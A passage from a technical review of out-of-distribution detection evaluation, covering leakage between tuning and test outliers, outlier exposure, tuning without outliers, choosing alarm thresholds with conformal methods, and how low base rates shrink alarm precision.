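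The largest loss they single out was for an ordinary binary classifier trained to tell the ID images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68 percent when the outliers came from a third dataset, with both network designs they tried. If it still passed 99 percent of ID images, that would mean it caught only 37 percent of the new outliers.

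Detectors with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally had the most inflated results in the two-dataset test. ODIN, which has few settings, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80 percent. Comparing each image pixel by pixel with the nearest training image beat the softmax baseline on average in both kinds of test. The softmax baseline and ODIN both worked better on the older VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 was the better image classifier.

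OD-test also uses the tuning outliers to set the threshold, so part of the accuracy drop that Shafaei and colleagues measured may come from misplaced thresholds rather than poorly separated scores. Suppose every ID image scores below 0.3, every tuning outlier above 0.9, and every test outlier near 0.6. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 both separate the ID images from the tuning outliers perfectly. On the test outliers, a threshold of 0.5 is also perfect, but a threshold of 0.8 misses them all, giving 50 percent accuracy. The AUROC is 100 percent in both cases, so comparing AUROCs would not reveal the misplaced threshold.

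The 308 triplets also vary in how much they leak. Tuning on one kind of noise and testing on another is a leak of the third grade, while tuning on noise and testing on photographs puts the detector at a greater disadvantage than a careful operator would. The average depends on this mixture, and it comes from small images and detectors from 2018 or earlier. The accuracies are now of historical interest, but the procedure can be used with any detector.

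### Separate tuning outliers in OpenOOD

Version 1.5 of OpenOOD made separate tuning data part of a standard benchmark. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues hold out 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and they keep those classes out of the test. For ImageNet-1K, they hold out 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software tries a detector's settings on the held-out images, then uses the settings with the highest AUROC for all the test sets. Zhang and colleagues also use the held-out images to choose which saved copy of a network to keep from its training. Making that choice on the test set can also leak information.

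Some leakage of the third grade remains, because the rest of Tiny ImageNet is one of the six outlier sets in the CIFAR-10 test, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the five in the ImageNet-1K test. The other sets come from different sources. But Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near-OOD average for CIFAR-10, so it is worth checking whether a detector's advantage also appears on CIFAR-100, the other near-OOD set.

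ID test data can also leak into tuning. In a later revision of their 2019 paper, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues pointed out that one detector's designers had used the same CIFAR validation images to tune and test it, which may have inflated the results. Tuning and testing need separate ID images, even if the test outliers played no part in tuning.

### Detectors that train on outliers

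Some detectors use outliers for more than choosing a few settings. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), the classifier itself trains on them. For an ID image x with correct class y and an outlier x′, the method minimises:

loss = −log f_y(x) + λ × H(U; f(x′))

Here f gives the class probabilities, U is the uniform distribution over the classes, and H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when f(x′) equals U. The first term rewards correct answers on ID images. The second rewards the network for giving every class the same probability on outliers. With ten classes, that probability is 0.1, and the softmax baseline gives such an outlier a novelty score of 0.9, the highest possible.

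Hendrycks and colleagues trained on outliers separate from the test outliers. They used a third set, of validation outliers, to choose a λ of 0.5 for images, and kept it the same for every test dataset. With OOD as the positive class, the average FPR95 of the softmax baseline fell from 34.9 to 9.5 percent for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7 to 38.5 percent for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers also became better at flagging emojis and street-view letters. Training on outliers can therefore help a network detect kinds it has not seen in training. The variety of the training outliers seems to matter, because when they used images distorted with noise instead, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and did no better on new outliers.

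For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, and the researchers removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. But Zhang and colleagues note that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection. If CIFAR-100 then supplies the test outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier hasn't seen those exact images, but it has trained on others from the same source. A collection of that size probably also contains other pictures of bottles and apples, which are CIFAR-100 classes.

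A more serious leak occurs when the training outliers and test outliers share classes, as Zhang and colleagues report happened in the first version of OpenOOD. If a network has trained on pictures of bottles as outliers and the test outliers include other pictures of bottles, it can detect those just by recognising bottles. Zhang and colleagues write that the overlap had "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

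OpenOOD v1.5 builds its clean set of training outliers from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. It removes 203 that are related to CIFAR classes and keeps the other 597. When ImageNet-1K is the in-distribution dataset, it supplies no training outliers, because collecting any that do not overlap with the test outliers proved difficult.

Even with separate classes, there is a leak of the third grade, because the 597 classes and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet. The table compares the AUROC of the softmax baseline with that of outlier exposure.

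| ID data | Outliers | Softmax baseline | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 84.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 89.02% |

On CIFAR-100, the gain is more than twice as large for near outliers, which include Tiny ImageNet, as for far ones. On far outliers, KNN did even better, with 82.40 percent, though it never trained on outliers. It measures the distance from an input's features to those of the nearest training images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. Both they and Hendrycks and colleagues found gains on unfamiliar kinds of outliers, but the gains are smaller and less certain in Zhang and colleagues' later test.

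### Tuning with no outliers

One way to avoid the leak is to design a detector with no settings to tune. Macêdo and colleagues changed the training objective so that an image's score for each class depends only on the distance from the image's features to a learned centre for that class. They multiply these distances by 10 during training and drop the multiplier afterwards. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the miss rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate fell from 67.8 percent with the ordinary softmax baseline to 23.0 percent, with almost no change in classification accuracy.

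Even a fixed constant can be tuned to the test outliers if researchers look at them when choosing it. Macêdo and colleagues justify the value 10 by noting that the spread of the class probabilities was already close to its maximum there, but they also plotted detection results for different values. Detection hardly changed above 10, so any information leak from the test outliers was probably small.

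Most detectors do have settings to tune. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the tuning data matters. In one experiment, they tuned several recent detectors on different datasets that OpenOOD supplies and plotted the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 for each test set. The spread was large enough to change the detectors' ranking in places. They give these spreads only in the plot, but their AUROC tables allow a similar comparison between three substitutes for real outliers.

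The first substitute is an image of random noise, which some earlier papers used for ImageNet. The second is an ID image altered by an adversarial attack. Both have a strength that someone has to choose, and earlier researchers apparently picked it by hand. The third is Mondal and colleagues' own proposal, which uses some of the training classes as stand-in outliers:

1. Choose M training classes at random and set them aside.
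2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes. The classes set aside are now novel to it.
3. Repeat with other random choices. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used M from 1 to 5 and ten choices for each, which makes 50 networks.
4. For each M, search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over the networks.
5. Draw new samples from the same ID and stand-in classes, and pick the M whose settings do best on them.
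6. Use those settings with the original network, which trained on all the classes.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the test outliers. VRA and PLF reshape the network's activations, as ReAct and ASH-B do, but have more adjustable settings.

| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
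| ASH-B | 1 | 78.4% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| KNN | 1 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| ReAct | 1 | 69.8% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| PLF | 7 | 65.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| VRA | 3 | 61.1% | 75.1% | 77.4% |

With the same network and test images, ASH-B ranked first and PLF fourth when the detectors were tuned on noise, but PLF ranked first and ASH-B last when they were tuned on held-out classes. Switching from noise to held-out classes raised VRA's score by 16 points and KNN's by less than half a point, so a comparison of these two detectors mostly reflects the choice of tuning data.

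Held-out classes gave a higher AUROC than both noise and adversarial images on some test sets but not all. The next table counts the test sets where they did. The CIFAR column covers two ID datasets with six outlier sets each, and the ImageNet column covers three combinations of ID dataset and network with five outlier sets each.

| Detector | Number of settings | CIFAR: best on, out of 12 | ImageNet: best on, out of 15 |
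|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| KNN | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH-B | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If the three methods were equally good, each would come first about four times out of 12 and five times out of 15. On CIFAR, held-out classes came first much more often than that for every detector except ASH-B. On ImageNet, they had a clear advantage only for PLF, and the other substitutes were usually better for detectors with one setting. (According to the paper's text, held-out classes came first on all five outlier sets for PLF on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but its figures show three.) These results broadly agree with OD-test, where more flexible detectors were also more sensitive to the tuning data.

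Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on OpenOOD's real outliers and call the results generally comparable. That is fair for near outliers, where the differences went both ways. For far outliers, all five detectors did worse without real tuning outliers on both ImageNet benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. PLF's AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell from 95.27 to 91.90 percent, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4.7 to 8.1 percent. Held-out classes come from the same collection as the ID images, so they probably prepare a detector better for near outliers than for far ones. OpenOOD's figures may also be inflated because its tuning images come from one of the far test sets.

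Their results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, show how much tuning on the test outliers can inflate a score. For PLF, the selection rule chose M = 10, which gave an average AUROC of 87.05 percent over the five test sets, while M = 30 would have given 87.97. For ASH-B and KNN, the rule's choice also scored about 0.9 points below the best one. A researcher who picked M by looking at the test results would have reported those extra points, a gain as large as many of the improvements that papers claim.

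The method takes a lot of computation because it needs many extra networks. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers and expect the computation to be a problem for large language models and for tasks that label every pixel. The settings also come from networks trained on fewer classes than the one in use, so they may not suit the full network as well.

### When knowing the outliers is fair

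Operators often know something about the outliers they will face. A company that sorts almonds expects glass, stones and wood, and should use pictures of them to tune its detector. Shafaei and colleagues agree that in practice the tuning outliers should be as varied as possible, and they leave it to practitioners to allow for how common or risky each kind is. Mondal and colleagues object that the available samples may not cover the outliers that actually arrive.

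Both points can be right. Suppose a detector tuned on glass misses 5 percent of new glass fragments and 40 percent of wood, while one tuned without outliers misses 15 percent of each. If four out of five foreign objects are glass, the first detector misses 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent overall, so it is the better choice. If wood makes up more than about 29 percent of the objects, the second is better. The company needs the miss rates on both materials to decide, and a test on glass alone would not measure the one on wood.

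Tuning on expected outliers is legitimate if the operator will have such samples before installing the detector, and if the evaluator reports results on unforeseen kinds separately. ODIN's original test did not meet the first condition for a general-purpose detector, because nobody installing one would have 1,000 examples from each future source of outliers, or know when to switch settings. Detectors being compared must also have the same prior knowledge. Otherwise, a detector that used 1,000 outliers may beat the softmax baseline, which used none, only because of the extra information.

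### A procedure for splitting the data

1. List every available source of outliers, and group those that share a collection, a camera, a class or a method of preparation. Keep each group together, because splitting a group image by image leads to a leak of the second grade.
2. Before running any detector, assign each group to one purpose: training, tuning or testing. Check that no class serves two purposes under different names.
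3. Divide the ID data into separate parts for training, tuning, setting the final alarm threshold, and testing. Keep near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, in the same part.
4. Write down everything that someone will choose, including the layer, the saved copy of the network and the image preparation as well as the detector's own settings. Give all the detectors the same tuning data and a similar number of trials.
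5. Choose one set of values for each detector from the tuning data alone, and use it for every test set.
6. If there are too few groups to reserve some for testing, rotate them. With five groups, tune on four and test on the fifth, five times over, and report the worst result as well as the average. The detector for installation can then use all five groups for tuning, with the rotated results as an estimate for an unforeseen kind.
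7. If no outliers are available, hold out training classes as stand-ins, and compare the chosen settings with those from noise or adversarial images. Large differences between the three are a reason to prefer a detector with fewer settings.
8. Run the finished detector on the test data once. If the result leads to any change in the detector, those test outliers have become tuning outliers, and the changed detector needs new ones.
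9. Publish the chosen values, the number of combinations tried and the grade of leak for each test set, with separate results for expected and unforeseen kinds of outlier.

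## Setting the alarm threshold

After tuning a detector, someone still has to choose its threshold, and AUROC is little help. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists but doesn't show where it is. The right threshold can also differ between the lab and deployment.

*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) gives an example from a related task, telling AI-written text from human writing. A network trained on one text collection reached an AUROC of 0.995 on local news, which was not in its training data. But its scores on the news shifted systematically, so the default threshold of 0.5 was no longer appropriate.

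A shift in scores can raise the false-alarm rate sharply without changing the AUROC. Suppose that ID and outlier scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.998, and a threshold of 1.645 gives 5 percent false alarms and 1 percent misses. If a new camera adds 1.5 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.998, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold rises to 44 percent.

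### Three sources for the threshold

An evaluator can take the threshold from ID scores alone, from tuning outliers, or from the test outliers themselves.

With only ID data, the evaluator can set the threshold at the score that, say, 5 percent of held-out ID inputs exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that trading false alarms off against misses requires known outliers. Miss rates can differ widely at the same false-alarm rate. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to one source of outliers and set its threshold to pass 95 percent of ID inputs. On their ImageNet benchmark, it missed 4.98 percent of outliers from that source and 35.32 percent of outliers from sources it had not seen. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.20 and 79.84 percent.

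An evaluator who has outliers for tuning can estimate both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, and choose a balance between them. The estimated miss rate holds only for outliers like those used for tuning, so OD-test sets the threshold on one outlier dataset and measures accuracy on another.

FPR95 takes its threshold from the test outliers whenever a paper counts OOD as positive, as Zhang and colleagues do. Each outlier dataset then gets its own threshold. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for ID data, 2 for near outliers and 5 for far outliers. The threshold that detects 95% of outliers is then about 0.4 for the near set and 3.4 for the far set.

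| Threshold | False alarms | Far outliers missed | Near outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36, from the far outliers | 0.04% | 5% | 91% |
| 0.36, from the near outliers | 36% | less than 0.01% | 5% |

A paper would report an FPR95 of 0.04 percent for far outliers and 36 percent for near ones, and perhaps an average of 18 percent. The two rates come from different thresholds. An operator who wants to catch 95 percent of both kinds has to accept false alarms on 36 percent of ordinary inputs, even on days when only far outliers appear.

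*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, treats ranking, calibration of the false-alarm threshold, and detection speed as separate priorities. In its harder cases, a detector could separate normal from abnormal scores, but its scores could still be slow to cross the calibrated threshold.

### One threshold for ODIN and SNGP

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the three sources on real detectors. For ODIN they used an existing network trained on CIFAR-10, and for SNGP they trained one themselves. They tested each detector on three outlier datasets, with thresholds set in three ways:

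- For each test dataset separately, at the point where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. They include this only as an ideal.
- On CIFAR-10 alone, so that 5 percent of its images raise an alarm.
- On CIFAR-100 as the tuning outliers, again where the two error rates are equal.

| Source of threshold | Detector | False alarms | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
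| Each test dataset | ODIN | same as misses | 4.71% | – | 18.51% |
| Each test dataset | SNGP | same as misses | 8.36% | 5.01% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10 alone | ODIN | 5.00% | 4.30% | 11.40% | 50.92% |
| CIFAR-10 alone | SNGP | 5.00% | 14.11% | 5.02% | 4.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 19.56% | 0.46% | 1.88% | 17.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 16.22% | 3.19% | 0.89% | 0.77% |

The top row of the table omits ODIN's result on LSUN because the printed value, 4.40 percent, cannot be right. A threshold that flags 4.40 percent of CIFAR-10 images flags fewer images than one that flags 5 percent, so it must miss at least 11.40 percent of LSUN.

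ODIN misses 18.51 percent of the SVHN house numbers with a threshold set for SVHN, and 50.92 percent with the threshold from CIFAR-10. The detector, its scores and its AUROC of 89.90 percent are the same in both cases.

CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, so catching its images requires a low threshold. On the three test sets, this threshold lets ODIN catch 384 more of every 10,000 outliers from Tiny ImageNet, 952 more from LSUN and 3,392 more from SVHN. It also produces nearly four times as many false alarms, an increase of 1,456 per 10,000 ordinary images. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often outliers occur.

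The choice of tuning outliers matters as much as the decision to use them. If Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had tuned ODIN's threshold on Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100, it would have flagged 4.71 percent of CIFAR-10 images (top row). That is slightly fewer than the 5 percent threshold flags, so ODIN would have missed at least 50.92 percent of the house numbers, rather than 17.00 percent.

SNGP does better than ODIN with a single threshold. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, its worst miss rate is 14.11 percent, compared with 50.92 percent for ODIN. On LSUN and SVHN, the threshold from CIFAR-10 is almost identical to the ideal one, so knowing the outliers would not have helped. ODIN is still the better choice for an operator who expects outliers like those in Tiny ImageNet.

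Thresholds do not transfer between detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues put a reasonable threshold for ODIN at about 0.55, while SNGP gives most ID images scores close to 0. They recommend choosing one threshold from ID data or from outliers not used in the final test, and using it for every outlier dataset.

In 2017, Liang and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to pass 95 percent of in-distribution images and found low miss rates on all their outlier datasets. The similarity of those datasets probably hid the problem that SVHN exposes, and may also have made the choice of tuning outliers look unimportant.

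### Whether it helps to know the threat in advance

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much knowing the outliers in advance helps in setting a threshold. They used the error label, under which an alarm is correct if the classifier is wrong.

Like Guérin and colleagues, they used three ID datasets, two networks per dataset and nine threats. The threats were three datasets of new classes, three image alterations and three adversarial attacks. They applied four methods to each network: the softmax baseline, Mahalanobis, Outside-the-Box and the energy score, which combines all of a classifier's raw outputs into one number. They tested each of the resulting 24 detectors, which they call monitors, on one threat at a time.

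For each monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues split the ID test images and the threat images in half. They kept one half of each for the final test and built four tuning sets:

- ID images only
- ID images and the threat in the final test
- ID images and the eight other threats
- ID images and all nine threats

The researchers tried every possible threshold on each tuning set and kept the one with the highest F1 score. In 116 of the 864 runs (24 × 9 × 4), or 13 percent, the chosen threshold rejected every input in the final test.

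This useless threshold can get a higher F1 than a sensible one when the classifier gets most of the tuning inputs wrong. Suppose it gets 800 of 1,000 wrong. A sensible threshold might reject 640 of the 800 wrong answers and 40 of the 200 right ones, for an F1 of 0.86. Rejecting everything gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.80, for an F1 of 0.89.

Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to repeat inputs from the smaller group until wrong answers made up between 40 and 60 percent of the tuning set, and then use F1 as before. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean:

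g-mean = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of right answers accepted)

In the example, the sensible threshold has a g-mean of √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. Rejecting everything has a g-mean of 0 because it accepts no right answers. Balanced F1 generally led to lower thresholds that missed fewer errors, while g-mean led to fewer needless rejections.

Across the 216 combinations of monitor and threat, the best-ranked tuning set contained ID images and the threat the monitor would later face. When the tuning set also included the other eight threats, adding the one the monitor would face made no significant difference, probably because the others outweighed it.

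Setting the threshold with the eight other threats, as a generic substitute for the coming one, gave better results than ID images alone when the metric was balanced F1, but worse results when it was g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. ID images alone gave a significantly better final g-mean, and final F1 did not differ significantly. They conclude that an operator who does not know what to expect should set the threshold on ID data alone, using g-mean. The eight other threats always included two of the same kind as the coming one, such as two other adversarial attacks, so they were more likely to help than they would be against an entirely new kind of threat.

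These tests compare ranks, so they show that knowing the threat helped consistently but not by how much. Dang and colleagues give the error rates for one case, a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 under an adversarial attack called FGSM. The AUROC is 0.848 in every row.

| Tuning set | Measure | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected | Final g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | Balanced F1 | 2.9% | 45.1% | 0.730 |
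| ID only | g-mean | 9.1% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
| ID and FGSM | Balanced F1 | 9.1% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
| ID and FGSM | g-mean | 12.1% | 28.7% | 0.791 |
| ID and other threats | Balanced F1 | 6.3% | 35.1% | 0.780 |
| ID and other threats | g-mean | 38.7% | 15.7% | 0.719 |

With g-mean as the measure, knowing in advance that the threat would be FGSM raised the final g-mean from 0.787 to 0.791, a negligible gain. With balanced F1, the gain was 0.057. This case may understate the value of knowing the threat. Dang and colleagues think ID images did unusually well here because FGSM changes the pictures so little.

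The bottom row shows how generic threats can do harm. Brightened or blurred images often get high novelty scores even though the classifier labels them correctly. Choosing the threshold by g-mean raised it so that fewer of these images would be rejected, and the monitor then missed 38.7 percent of the wrong answers.

The "ID only" tuning set in this experiment includes ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which stand in for future errors. This differs from simply flagging the top 5 percent of ID scores. For a CIFAR-10 network that is 93 percent accurate, half of the test set contains about 350 misclassified images. The method therefore needs correct labels for the ID images, but no outliers.

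Dang and colleagues also tried the usual rule of accepting 95 percent of the right answers. Thresholds chosen by g-mean gave better final F1 and g-mean, while the 95 percent rule gave better precision and fewer needless rejections. This is partly because g-mean gives the two error rates equal weight. An operator whose staff can check only a few alarms a day may prefer the 95 percent rule.

### How many clean inputs a threshold needs

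A threshold based on ID scores is an estimate from a sample, and another sample would have put it elsewhere. Suppose the evaluator has n clean inputs, meaning ID inputs with no outliers among them, and wants a false-alarm rate of α. The usual method is to sort the scores from lowest to highest, take the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and flag any later input that scores higher. This is the threshold rule of conformal prediction, which guarantees an average false-alarm rate of at most α over repeated samples, provided that later ID inputs come from the same source as the clean ones.

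The guarantee covers the average false-alarm rate over many samples, but an operator has only one. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on robot control, states that if the threshold is the kth of n scores, the share of later ID inputs that pass follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 1,000 inputs and a threshold at the 961st score, the false-alarm rate averages 4 percent and has about a 90 percent chance of being between 3 and 5 percent.

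The next table applies this formula to a 5 percent target and compares the results with measurements from *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial images. The measured column gives the mean and standard deviation over random samples from 12 combinations of dataset and network.

| Clean inputs | 95% range of the false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 6.13% ± 2.63 |
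| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 4.92% ± 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 4.95% ± 0.53 |

An operator who sets the threshold with 100 clean inputs and plans for 5 percent false alarms could easily get twice as many. The measured average of 6.13 percent is also above the target, perhaps because the same 100 inputs were used to put the detector's scores on a common scale. With 10,000 clean inputs, the measured spread is wider than the formula predicts, probably because the inputs used to check the rate were also a limited sample.

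*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 inputs for most purposes, based on a 10 percent error target. Lower targets need more, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of clean inputs above the threshold. With a 5 percent target, 1,000 inputs leave about 50 above the threshold, so the relative error is about 14 percent. A 0.1 percent target needs 50,000 inputs for the same precision. With only 1,000, the threshold would be the highest score in the sample.

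An operator who must not exceed the target false-alarm rate can choose a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to use the same beta distribution to find a threshold that keeps the rate under α with a stated probability. For a 5 percent target and 90 percent confidence, the threshold is the second-highest of 100 clean scores, the 41st-highest of 1,000, or the 472nd-highest of 10,000. The average false-alarm rates are then 2.0, 4.1 and 4.7 percent. Smaller samples need stricter thresholds, which miss more outliers. If ID and outlier scores are normally distributed with equal spreads and the AUROC is 0.95, the miss rates are about 39, 28 and 26 percent, compared with 25 percent at exactly 5 percent false alarms.

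### When ordinary inputs change

Using more clean inputs to set the threshold does not help if they differ from the ordinary inputs the detector meets in use. The most avoidable form of this mistake is setting the threshold on training data. A network fits its training images more closely than new ones, so new ID images tend to look slightly novel. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 settings with images, text and documents. With a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, thresholds set on training data gave an average rate of 19.4 percent, while thresholds set on held-out ID data gave 10.0 percent.

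Changes in image quality can do more damage. *A Few Large Shifts* set a threshold using 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and then tested it on several altered versions of other CIFAR-10 images.

| Change to the images | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, threshold reset on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
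| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The severity of the change also matters. When random noise changed each pixel by at most 4 or 8 of its 256 possible levels, the false-alarm rate stayed just under 5 percent. At 32 levels it was 17.51 percent, even though the evaluators kept only images whose predicted class had not changed. Altered images also cause false alarms when the threshold is set using outliers, which Yang and colleagues found in all seven detectors they examined on ImageNet-OOD.

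Including altered images among the clean inputs can help, but the sample has to cover every change that the system should tolerate. In a related experiment from *A Few Large Shifts*, a threshold set only on cropped images gave false-alarm rates of 5.00 percent on crops and 26.61 percent on mirror images. When the sample included crops, mirror images and noisy images, the rate was between 4.26 and 5.61 percent on each type, but the share of attacks caught fell from 96.12 to 88.41 percent.

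The false-alarm rate can also drift when only the mix of classes changes, because a single threshold usually flags some classes more often than others. Suppose a detector flags 12 percent of cats and 4.2 percent of each of nine other classes. If the ten classes are equally common, the overall rate is 5 percent. If cats come to make up half of the inputs, it rises to 8.1 percent. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of random class mixes for a CIFAR-10 network and found that the rate strayed further from 5 percent as the mix moved away from the original. The deviation was only about 1 percentage point, but they note that this can mean many extra alarms where nearly all inputs are ordinary.

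Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class, which requires a separate sample for each threshold. An evaluator with 1,000 clean inputs and ten classes has about 100 inputs per class, and by the formula above, the rate for a single class could be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.9 percent.

After installation, an operator can reset the threshold on recent inputs, but only if someone can tell which of them are ordinary. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 ordinary inputs used to score above some level, and the operator tolerates those 100 false alarms. Now 145 in every 1,000 inputs score above it. The ordinary inputs may have changed, and all 145 may be ordinary. Or 50 of the 1,000 may be outliers, while 95 of the other 950 score above the level, the same rate as before. If the scores are distributed alike in both cases, no method can tell the two apart without labels. To stay at 100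 false alarms in case the ordinary inputs have changed, the method can flag only 100 of the 145. If 50 of them are outliers, it will catch at most 69 percent of those outliers.

Balachandran proves this limit in general and proposes a way to reset the threshold without labels. In his tests, the method's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2 percent, well under the 10 percent target, and it caught a median of 67 percent as many outliers as a threshold set with perfect information. Letting a detector update itself is riskier. He also tested detectors that add the most novel-looking recent inputs to a stored collection of outliers. When outliers were rare and came in bursts, the collection soon consisted mostly of ordinary inputs, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

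An operator can do better if people label some inputs during use. *ASAT* (2025) describes a system that uses these labels to update both the score and the threshold while keeping the false-alarm rate within a limit. This guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the kinds of outlier stay the same. If those kinds change, *ASAT* suggests detecting the change and starting again.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

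1. Write down the highest tolerable false-alarm rate before looking at any outlier scores.
2. Collect clean inputs from the place where the system will run, and use none that served for training or tuning. Divide 50 by the target rate to get the number needed, which is 1,000 for 5 percent and 5,000 for 1 percent. Count near-duplicates, such as successive video frames, as one input.
3. Include the ordinary variation that the system should accept, such as different lighting or cameras, and check the false-alarm rate for each kind separately.
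4. Set the threshold with the formula for k, or with the stricter version if exceeding the target would be serious.
5. If samples of the expected outliers are available, use half of them to see whether moving the threshold would be worthwhile, and keep the other half for the final test. Do not add unrelated outliers to make up the numbers.
6. If software searches for the threshold, use g-mean or the actual costs of the two errors rather than F1 on an unbalanced sample. Check that the result does not reject everything.
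7. Freeze the threshold and apply it to every test set. Report the false-alarm rate once and the miss rate for each outlier dataset, including the worst.
8. Repeat the test with the threshold slightly higher and slightly lower. If a small move changes either error rate a lot, say so in the report.
9. Compute the false-alarm rate for each class. If the rates differ widely and the class mix is likely to change, consider separate thresholds for the classes that have enough clean inputs.
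10. After installation, have someone label a random sample of inputs at regular intervals, including inputs that raised no alarm. If the target is 5 percent and 70 of 1,000 ordinary inputs raise alarms, the ordinary inputs have probably changed, and the threshold needs a new clean sample.

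## Correcting for how rare novel inputs are

The person who answers a detector's alarms needs to know its precision, the share of those alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the detector's two error rates and on the base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are novel. The base rate is far higher in most test sets than it is likely to be in deployment, so precision measured on those sets is usually much too high.

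### From the base rate to precision

Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and F the false-alarm rate. Out of N inputs, Nπ are novel, and the detector flags NπD of them. The other N(1 − π) are ordinary, and it flags N(1 − π)F of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and 0.1 percent of them are novel, a detector that catches 95 percent of novel inputs and flags 5 percent of ordinary ones will catch, on average, 9.5 of the 10 novel inputs and raise about 500 false alarms each day. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

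| Base rate | Novel inputs per day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.19% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. Once novel inputs are rare, making them rarer hardly changes the number of false alarms, but the number of correct alarms falls in proportion to the base rate.

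The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = odds that an input is novel × D/F

Here D/F, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is 19. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a flag therefore raises the odds that an input is novel from 1:999 to 19:999. Catching every novel input would raise D/F only to 20, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 38.

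*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software flags all 20 of those records, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2 percent. Axelsson believed that if precision were low, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate.

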